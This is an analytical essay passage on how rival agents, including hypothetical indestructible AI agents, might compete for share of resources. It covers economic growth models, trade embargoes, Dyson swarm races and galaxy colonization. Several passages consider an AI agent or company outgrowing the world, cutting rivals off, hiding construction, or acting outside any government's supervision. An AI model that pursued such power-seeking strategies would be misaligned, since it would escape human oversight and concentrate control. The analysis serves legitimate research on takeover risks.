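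Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a two-period example in which patience leads to open war. Two rivals can settle in the first period, but then both have to arm again in the second. If they fight, the winner eliminates the loser and never has to arm again. When m is 1, rivals that give the second period a tenth of the weight of the first will fight only if war destroys less than about 4% of the resources. If they weigh both periods equally, they will fight even if war destroys up to 20%. McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested a related theory in the laboratory in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. They found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important, which the theory had predicted.

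Much of the benefit of war in this example comes from getting rid of the rival. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) makes elimination an explicit choice by letting states invest in a technology for it. No technology can eliminate an indestructible agent. However, Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that their reasoning still holds if the loser survives, as long as it ends up weak enough compared with the winner. If its factories are vulnerable, an indestructible agent could still face a war meant to leave it too poor to compete.

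### Competing for share without taking anything

*The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models two investors that cannot affect each other's wealth. Each divides its money between two assets and reinvests everything. An investor's resource share is its relative wealth, which is its fraction of their combined wealth. The paper examines how much risk an investor should take to maximize its expected share.

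Lo and colleagues start from the Kelly rule, which takes its name from a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. An investor that follows it chooses the mix of assets with the highest average logarithm of returns, because that mix gives the fastest growth over a long run of bets. In their example, a risky asset either doubles or halves in each period, with equal chances, and a safe asset keeps its value. The risky asset returns 25% on average, but the wealth of an investor that puts everything into it typically doesn't grow, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. An investor that puts half its wealth into the risky asset multiplies its wealth by 1.5 in a good period and 0.75 in a bad one. One good and one bad period together give a gain of 12.5%, or about 6% per period, and no other mix does better.

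Lo and colleagues prove that if an investor who wants a larger share faces a rival that follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, the investor's best reply is to follow it too, whatever their starting shares and the investor's time horizon. Two agents that care only about their relative positions can therefore settle on the same investments as two agents that ignore each other and want the fastest long-run growth, because neither has a reason to change its strategy alone.

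Starting shares matter when the rival departs from the rule. The table shows the fraction an investor should put at risk to maximize its expected share after one period, calculated by applying Lo and colleagues' formula to their two assets.

| Investor's starting share | Rival risks 20% | Rival risks 50% (Kelly) | Rival risks 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
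| 80% | 39% | 50% | 61% |

The poorer investor should do roughly the opposite of its rival. If the richer investor gambles and wins, the poorer one will have a small share whatever it did. If the richer investor gambles and loses, the total shrinks, and each unit the poorer one kept safe is a larger part of what remains. If the richer investor is cautious, the poorer one should gamble almost everything, since its rival would have no matching gain if the gamble succeeded. The richer investor has more to lose from a difference in luck, so it should move part of the way towards its rival's strategy.

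For longer horizons, Lo and colleagues prove these patterns only for rivals close to the Kelly rule, and they assume that an investor chooses its mix once and never changes it. In their numerical example, the best mix does not converge to the Kelly mix as the horizon lengthens.

Over an unlimited time, an investor whose long-run growth rate is higher than its rival's ends up with a share approaching 100%, whatever share it started with. Suppose an investor starts with 20% of the total wealth and follows the Kelly rule, while its rival puts 80% of its own wealth at risk each period. The investor typically grows by about 6% per period and the rival by about 4%. The investor would typically catch up after about 68 periods and hold 80% of the total after about 136. The rival would be marginalised even though it kept getting richer and nobody took anything from it.

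### How well the models fit indestructible agents

The models make different assumptions about what the agents own and whether a rival can take it.

| Model | What the agents own | How one can take from another |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado-Vega and Lee | Shares of one pie, which either can enlarge for both | It wins a fixed fraction of the pie, but only if the other is not defending |
| Hirshleifer | Resources that each uses to produce or to fight | It seizes resources by force |
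| Skaperdas and Syropoulos | Resources that can grow over time | It gains through conflict, which can be more or less effective |
| Lo and colleagues | Separate wealth | It can't |

The trade-off in Delgado-Vega and Lee's model disappears when each agent has its own economy. Suppose A and B each own 1.75 units. If A builds one more unit and keeps it, A has 2.75 of 4.5 units, or 61%. Taking an eighth of a shared total would have raised A's share from 50% to 62.5%, so growing raises its share almost as much as a successful taking would, and B keeps everything it owned. An agent with its own mines and power plants can therefore gain share by growing, and has less reason to stop.

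AI agents might still share a power grid, a chip supply chain or a body of published research. They might also sign a treaty that divides all new production between them in agreed proportions. Each would then receive only part of what it added, and could spend its effort arguing for a larger share instead of producing more. This could happen even between agents whose holdings are completely safe from force. Delgado-Vega and Lee's model describes this situation well, and it implies that pooling resources could itself stop growth if the proportions are open to renegotiation. Fixing the proportions permanently would set κ to zero and remove the problem, provided that the agents could enforce them.

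The contest models fit agents that are sure to survive but can lose their holdings to others. They apply much less well to agents with a reliable defence, because agents in these models fight for the chance of winning something.

Lo and colleagues' model comes closest to agents with safe, separate holdings, but its investors always have room to expand, and each keeps earning the same returns whatever the other owns. If the agents were claiming asteroids or sunlight, every claim would leave less for the other, and an agent using the strategy that grows fastest over an unlimited future might arrive too late to claim them. Lo and colleagues also assume that a large fortune earns the same percentage return as a small one, so their model leaves out any tendency for a lead to widen by itself.

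## Whether a lead in growth widens by itself

One AI agent may grow faster than another for a temporary reason, such as a supply of cheap power. The slower agent faces a greater threat if size itself speeds growth, because the larger agent's lead then widens without any further advantage.

### Constant rates and rising rates

Equal growth rates leave shares unchanged, however fast both agents grow. If two agents start at the same size and grow at continuous rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio of their sizes after t years is e^(0.05t), which reaches 99 to 1 after about 92 years. Rates of 6% and 1% would take as long, since only the five-point difference matters. A one-point difference would take about 460 years, and a 23-point difference about 20 years.

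The faster agent has to keep up its five-point advantage for all 92 years, and nothing in the arithmetic helps it do so. Hyperbolic growth, a simple kind of superexponential growth, is different. Output follows

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is half as large again also grows half as fast again. In the table, A starts with an output of 60 units a year, B starts with 40, and k is 0.0005 for both.

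| Year | kt | A's output | B's output | A's growth rate | B's growth rate | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.010 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 0.015 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 32 | 0.016 | 1,500 | 111 | 75% | 5.6% | 93% |

B's output nearly triples and its growth speeds up, yet its share falls from 40% to 7%. A's only advantage is that it started larger, and its technology and management are no better than B's.

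The formula gives A infinite output in year 34, which is impossible, so real growth would have to depart from the formula before then. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI improves in rounds, because somebody has to train a model or build a chip before using it to make the next one. Unless the time per round shrinks towards zero, output stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

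A lead can still widen greatly without reaching infinity. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level. If A starts at 60 and B at 40, A's share is 69% after one round, 83% after two and 96% after three. Ord expects a period of superexponential progress to end once the rounds can't get any shorter, so the follower's share depends on how many rounds happen before then.

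### Why AI might make larger economies grow faster

In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without any aggression. His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work, and robots for physical tasks. A country today can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less. With AGI and robots, the country could use its output to add labour too. Doubling both roughly doubles output, which is enough for steady exponential growth. A larger economy can also fund more research, which makes its machines and workers more productive, and this feedback can raise the growth rate.

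The research feedback works only if new ideas don't become too hard to find. Ord describes a standard equation for AI systems that improve their own efficiency, A, with a fixed amount of compute. The speed of improvement is proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.9, each doubling lowers it by about 13%, and the explosion fizzles out.

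*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between fields of research, and from higher output to research budgets. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

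For one country to leave the others far behind, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up that much, but thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

The table assumes that A and B don't trade with other economies. If several economies trade freely, their combined size matters more than the size of any one of them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

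The same condition would apply to AI agents. Suppose the largest agent has 40 units and two others have 30 each. If all three stay apart, the largest outgrows the other two. But if the two smaller agents pool their economies, they become the 60-unit economy in the table, and the 40-unit agent ends up with 7%.

Davidson thinks a single country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The American share is 25%, so it can't itself rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring it to 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

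A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking, for instance, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that no other country can quickly reproduce. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a temporary loss. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would keep that share and could still outgrow the others. It could also decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

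How long the loss would last depends on when the leader cuts trade. Under the hyperbolic formula, a fall to a third of its output would set A back about 67 years at the start of the table but less than three years in year 32. Davidson's suggestion that a country might give up only a few weeks of growth therefore applies late in an explosion, when output is doubling about every week.

### Copying the leader

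Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A follower can buy, take apart or read about technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computing on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce.

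Keeping its technology at home would also be expensive for a leading country. American AI could supply cheap expertise, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to convert existing factories to make robots, which would then build more robots there. American companies would compete to make these very profitable sales, and the government would have to stop them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only by making a concerted effort to block diffusion. An alliance might do this against authoritarian rivals, or a small group might do it after seizing power in the leading country.

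A commenter on the essay expected AI to reduce leaks. If a leader's technology advanced at a hundred times the normal pace, human engineers abroad would still take months or years to understand each new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would get harder too, because a company whose researchers are all AI systems has no employees for spies to recruit. Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but thought that sales and publications spread more technology than spies do. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a technology starts with clues.

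The commenter was imagining humans copying a superhuman AI's designs, whereas Davidson assumed that the followers would also have powerful AI. In a contest between AI agents, both sides have AI by definition, which favours Davidson's view, although a follower with much weaker AI might still copy too slowly.

Under the hyperbolic formula, a lead of a few months can stay harmless or become overwhelming, depending on whether copying accelerates as fast as invention. Suppose B copies everything A does but is always six months behind. A has 52% of the total five years before the formula reaches infinity, 67% six months before and 88% one month before. If copying also speeds up, so that B's delay is always half the time left, A's share stays at 60%.

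### Splits on the winning side

If a majority can outgrow a minority, part of that majority can later outgrow the rest of it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal economies. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 outgrow the other 25. Anybody who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that people join coups despite similar risks, and that AI might help the members of a bloc make binding promises not to split. The replies Davidson finds most persuasive are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. A single AI agent with more than half of all output would face even less risk of a split if its copies all shared the same goals. A coalition of agents with different goals would face the full risk, since each member might be in the next group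 that the others abandon.

### One company against the world

A company is better able than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals. Davidson considers a company that uses a temporary monopoly on the best AI to acquire $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company has nine months before a rival catches up, its capital has to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

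At the one-year doubling time that Davidson expected soon after AGI, nine months would produce only about $1.7 trillion, so the company would probably not succeed, according to the essay. A commenter noted that the first doubling could take as long as 2.4 months if the pace of production doubled with every three doublings. Davidson later decided that the time should be counted from after AI had made its rapid software gains, and raised his estimate of the company's chances.

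The calculation leaves out the company's suppliers. In the discussion of the essay, Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the second-placed AI company instead. If the leading company had to give its suppliers much of what it gained, it might never own more than half of the world's capital.

### Head starts that fade and leads that grow

Whether a lead fades or grows depends on the balance between copying and feedback. Sytsma (2026) models this balance in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma uses "first-mover advantage" for a head start that may fade, and "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up on its own.

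The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the head start has ended, the first two gaps change as follows, with each gap measured in logarithms:

change in quality gap = λ₁ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ₂ × use gap

When λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, copying and imitation shrink the gaps, but the gaps still widen overall if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. Here β is the strength of learning from use (unrelated to the β in Ord's equation), and ρ is how far better AI leads to wider use.

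In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The feedback product βρ is 0.005, far below the product of the λs, 0.0625, so even a large head start fades. In another, both λs are −0.2, so imitation alone would halve each gap in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for the product of the λs, and even a small head start grows. A lead can therefore widen without AI that directly speeds up its own improvement.

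A shortage of hardware can slow this process, but it can also protect a leader. If the leader spends its higher income on more data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more, while the follower can't afford to match it.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. Roughly a fifth of the runs ended in convergence regardless of the head start, while between 39% and 62% produced a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. Longer head starts mostly made the gaps larger. These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing lead in quality into more than 60% of the runs. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. A self-reinforcing lead can also grow slowly. In the diverging runs that didn't reach a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average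 only about 30% higher after 20 years.

### Why many economists doubt an explosion

Output may depend on tasks that AI can't speed up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". A simple version of their production formula has two tasks:

output = 1 / (1/X + 1/Y)

If X and Y are both 2, output is 1. Making X a thousand times larger raises output only to 1.998, and no increase in X can raise it above 2. Machines have to take over Y as well before output can grow much further.

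Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that growth can't take off until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

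Ideas may also be getting harder to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites evidence that research has become less productive across many industries, so each bottleneck takes more effort to break through. Some economists' forecasts for AI are also far below explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu expects it to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points.

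In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic colleagues, economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, expert forecasters and members of the public each gave a median forecast for American growth of about 2.5% a year. The survey ended in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect later progress. But some observers expect far more. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered, because its author expects automation to come sooner.

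The argument about weak links is strong for an economy that still needs people. It is weaker for a self-sufficient AI agent, which by definition doesn't need them, although such an agent could still run short of a mineral or have to wait for a slow physical process. A rival that controls the scarce input also gains bargaining power.

Fast growth does not necessarily widen a lead. If every agent has access to the same discoveries, growth could accelerate for all of them without changing their shares. A lead widens only if an agent's growth depends mostly on its own output and research.

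### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that this share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, offers two interpretations of such figures. AI may be starting to accelerate its own development, or it may be an ordinary tool, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

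In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

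Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more confident the next month. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) quotes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long as before. AI could also be contributing while the rate of progress stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Still, the October figures deserve more weight for the period they cover, because they are measurements and Kavukcuoglu's remark is a judgement.

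The strongest claims of acceleration come from forecasters. The AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably beginning with models less capable than the best.

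This evidence suggests that AI feeds back into AI research to some extent, but it doesn't establish that the feedback is strong enough to make growth superexponential. It is also weak evidence about how shares will change. A lab's AI widens the lab's lead only if rivals lack similarly good tools, and labs sell many of their best tools. According to The Decoder, some Google DeepMind employees may use Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors.

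### A rival that can be cut off but not attacked

If an indestructible agent falls behind, the leader can still refuse to trade with it. The hyperbolic formula gives a rough idea of how much this slows both agents' growth. Suppose free trade makes A and B grow as one economy of 100 units, with k still at 0.0005. Both then start growing at 5% a year, and A's share stays at 60%. Without trade, A starts at 3% and B at 2%.

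| Year 10 | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| No trade from the start | 86 | 50 | 63% |

After ten years, A has given up 34 units of output to gain three points of share. An agent that cares only about absolute gains would keep trading. An agent that wants share might cut B off, but it would do better to wait. Suppose A trades freely until year 18, when it has 600 units and B has 400, and then stops. From then on, everything happens ten times faster than in the first table, so A reaches a 93% share a little after year 21 instead of in year 32, and has ten times the output at that point.

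B should therefore not take years of peaceful trade as a sign that A will keep trading. It can use those years to learn to make what it imports, find other partners, or ask A for a binding commitment while A still needs something from B. Waiting is also risky for A, because A's technology may spread while the two trade, and if B passes 50% first, B will be the one that gains from a split.

A follower can also refuse to trade. Sytsma simulated a package of restrictions on a leader's advanced chips, supply chains and hardware investment, imposed once the leader's income was five times the follower's. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years in about two thirds of the cases where the lead came from use and investment, but in only 6% of cases where better AI directly sped up further improvement. The restrictions worked better when imposed before the gap reached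 five to one. The model has no explicit trade between the blocs, so it can't show how much the restrictions would hurt the follower.

Indestructibility helps the follower most after the leader's growth slows. One commenter on Davidson's essay thought a leading AI company would use its lead to sabotage rivals, and Davidson called this perhaps the strongest argument that a company could outgrow the world. But no leader can profitably cripple an indestructible agent. The follower can keep working on its own technology even under a complete embargo, and it can catch up if the leader eventually reaches the limits of what technology allows.

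Davidson argues that a leader with 90% of world output could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources in proportion to its wealth. The follower may then have nothing left to expand into, so an embargo that lasts only until the leader has claimed those resources could be enough to marginalise the follower for good.

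## Physical estimates of a race for the Sun's energy and other stars

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than half a billionth of the total. If two AI agents could both build in space, their shares of the remaining sunlight would soon matter far more than anything they held on Earth.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Davidson, writing for Forethought, argued that claiming the solar system's resources could make a temporary lead permanent. If the leader took 90% of them, the others would still have only a tenth of the energy, even if they later learned everything it knew.

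A country might also use space to increase its share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. A 60% share seems the natural guess, since other countries can build spacecraft too and would resist if they expected to lose everything. But the leader might start expanding into space first, and it might reassure the others by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

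The value of a head start depends on how fast space industry doubles. Suppose A has 60% of output and B has 40%, each sends out self-copying factories in proportion to its output, and the factories keep doubling at the same rate until they use up everything within reach.

| Head start, in doubling times | A's final share if A starts first | A's final share if B starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
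| 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 86% | 27% |
| 3 | 92% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 4% |

A reaches 90% with a head start of about 2.6 doublings. That is two years and seven months if factories double once a year, or eleven weeks if they double every month. So the answer to Davidson's question is yes, provided A can get this far ahead before B reacts. B could do the same to A, because a head start of one doubling outweighs A's advantage in size. Both results hold without the superexponential growth described in the previous section.

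### How fast a Dyson swarm could grow

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to throw material off the planet, make it into collectors, and use the extra power to throw off more.

Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions show why Mercury could be turned into solar collectors so quickly. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts. A third of this becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to lift about 33 kilograms of material a second. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre. Processing the material and putting it in orbit takes five years, and in that time each square kilometre lifts enough for about 670 more.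 Six such rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. In their simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four.

Heat could slow those last years considerably. Pulling Mercury apart in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If 1% of that stayed behind as heat, the surface would reach about 2,400 kelvin, well above the melting point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a worry but do not model it. Asteroids would be easier to cool because they have much more surface area relative to their mass.

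In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone prefers asteroids and estimates that construction would take 20 to 60 years. When a commenter asked where the range came from, Stone called it a subjective opinion, based mostly on an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. The commenter thought construction could be much faster. If heat were no obstacle, a colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years.

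In Stone's model, the first builder has about 80 times its original collector area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival that starts four years late therefore has to launch about 80 times as much equipment as the first builder did to match it. If the first builder spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion, and might not be able to manufacture that much equipment in time.

One of Stone's energy figures is wrong, though the error does not affect the argument. The essay says a thousandth of a swarm would produce 700 million times more energy than Earth. But a thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 19 billion times the 20 trillion watts that people use. Stone is right that a builder with a thousandth of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a full one, because growing from one square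 kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, and the builder has completed 45 of them.

### Would a rival wait four years?

The 80-fold gap arises only if the rival does nothing for four years. As the commenter quoted in the first section objected, nobody with self-replicating industry would choose to wait even one year. If rivals have similar technology and notice each other's preparations, head starts might last only weeks, in which case the table above gives shares close to the starting shares.

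Stone replied that rivals might be growing in different places. A country could be fully occupied with its economy or survival on Earth while a weaker one put all its resources into space. An asteroid-mining company might also have most of the necessary equipment in orbit before anyone saw it as a competitor for the Sun's energy.

Secrecy could lengthen the gap. Collectors about a millimetre thick are almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and the Sun hides anything directly behind it. Stone gives only a 20% chance that somebody could hide a swarm this way, and not for long. Another commenter doubted even that, arguing that today's space industry is as far from a self-replicating asteroid factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern gigafactory. Building such a factory quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide.

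A capable AI agent would presumably watch for a rival's factories, so a long, unnoticed head start seems unlikely between agents of similar ability. It is more plausible when one agent can build self-copying factories and the other can't yet. The head start then lasts as long as the technological lead, and the faster the factories copy themselves, the less of the solar system is left for the other agent.

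Even rivals that start together may not be able to share the Sun peacefully. An inner swarm can shade an outer one, as the first section described, and it takes fewer resources to build, because a full swarm at a quarter of Mercury's distance from the Sun needs only a sixteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. Each builder therefore has a reason to move as close to the Sun as its equipment can withstand. A thin black plate facing the Sun settles at about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance and twice that at a quarter of the distance, so the agent with the most heat-resistant design could get the best position.

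### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets all countries explore and use space, but bars them from appropriating any of it by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers material that a company extracts.

The United States holds that extracting resources in space does not violate the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation. Under the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, American citizens may own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids, subject to the country's international obligations. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, take the same view of extraction. They also provide for "safety zones" around a site, where others should avoid harmful interference.

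In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill calls the American position very permissive and notes that it is unclear which private uses of space would break the Outer Space Treaty. A company with collectors around the Sun could argue that it was using sunlight and claiming no territory. A rival could answer that filling every good orbit amounts to appropriation by occupation. Plans for data centres in orbit may raise smaller versions of this dispute much sooner.

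The law would be a weak barrier in any case. A country can leave the treaty with one year's notice, which might be less time than its rivals would need to respond. The treaty also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, but an AI agent that answered to no government would have nobody to supervise it.

### Reaching other galaxies

Reaching other stars would take only a small share of the energy from a completed Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine probes that carry a "replicator", a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself and everything else it needs. They assume it weighs 30 grams, citing acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into trees. A large fixed machine at home launches each probe, so most of the probe's launch mass is the rocket it needs for braking.

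| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times assume that a full swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into power and that half of this power ends up in the probes. They are the times needed to launch at least two probes to every galaxy within reach. With a 500-tonne replicator, the upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the 80% case would take 11,400 years.

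Armstrong and Sandberg regard intergalactic dust as one of the weakest parts of their estimate. A grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe travelling at 99% of light speed, and they calculate that at this speed about 31 probes must set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. The number rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, each of those galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes.

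*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (Millidge, 2026) makes more cautious assumptions about equipment. It assumes probes of about 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, with between 100 and 1,000 sent to each galaxy. Even a few trillion launches would need about 0.1% of the Sun's energy over a few thousand years. The energy estimates therefore range from hours to a few years of the Sun's total output, which is tiny for an agent with a Dyson swarm. Building a machine that still works after billions of years in space is harder than supplying the energy to launch it.

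Speed matters more to an agent's final share than launch energy does, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), light leaving Earth now can reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, and a spacecraft that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of that distance. The reachable volume is therefore proportional to the cube of the speed. A spacecraft travelling at 50% of light speed can reach 12.5% of the volume that light can, while one at 90% can reach 73% and one at 99% can reach 97%. Probes that coast reach less because the expansion of space gradually slows them. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes get only about half as far as they would at constant speed.

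An agent that wants energy for its own use has no reason to compete for the more distant galaxies. Millidge estimates that it could send a useful amount of energy home only from within about 5 billion light years, a region with 1% to 8% of the reachable energy. Colonies farther away would eventually lose contact with home forever. An agent that wants as much of the universe as possible arranged in a certain way would still have reason to compete for those galaxies.

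It would also need colonies that kept sharing its goals. Armstrong and Sandberg think this is easier if probes fly straight to their targets, because then only one or two generations of copies separate a colony from its founder.

### Starting later and arriving first

A head start is less valuable between stars than around the Sun, because a faster probe launched later can overtake an earlier one. Suppose A launches a probe at 90% of light speed, and ten years later B launches one at 91%. At t years after A's launch, A's probe has travelled 0.90t light years and B's has travelled 0.91(t − 10). These distances are equal when t is 910, so B's probe overtakes A's 819 light years from the Sun.

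A is the first to reach everything closer than that, which includes at most several million of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars. B reaches the rest first, and its lead grows with distance. B arrives about 1,200 years ahead of A at 100,000 light years, and about 30,000 years ahead at Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is plenty of time to build a Dyson swarm.

B's faster probes need only about 9% more kinetic energy per unit of mass than A's. This energy is proportional to γ − 1, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²) and v is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed. The value of γ − 1 is 1.294 for A and 1.412 for B.

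A therefore has a reason to delay its launch until waiting for a better launcher is no longer worthwhile, or to launch much faster at the start. Raising the speed from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times the energy and more shielding. But the closer A's probe gets to light speed, the less B can gain by sending a faster one. If A's probe travels at 99.999% of light speed and has a ten-year lead, even a beam of light from B would need about a million light years to catch it. Such a race favors whoever first gets close to light speed, and it could lead both agents to use up resources they would otherwise have kept.

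### The cost of waiting

An agent with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting. Ord calculates that the volume within reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies. At that rate, the loss would take 50 million years to reach 1%. Waiting would be worthwhile if each year of delay made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

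Delay matters much more when A has a rival. With no rival, A loses about two billionths of the universe within its reach by waiting ten years. If B launches at the start of those ten years and both have equally fast probes, B reaches every galaxy first. Whether A loses everything depends on how quickly B can secure what it reaches. Stone guesses that a new arrival would need about twenty years to build even a primitive Dyson swarm, and that fights between spacecraft before then would favour the attacker. If both guesses are right, B's ten-year lead would result in a great many fights but would not determine who won them.

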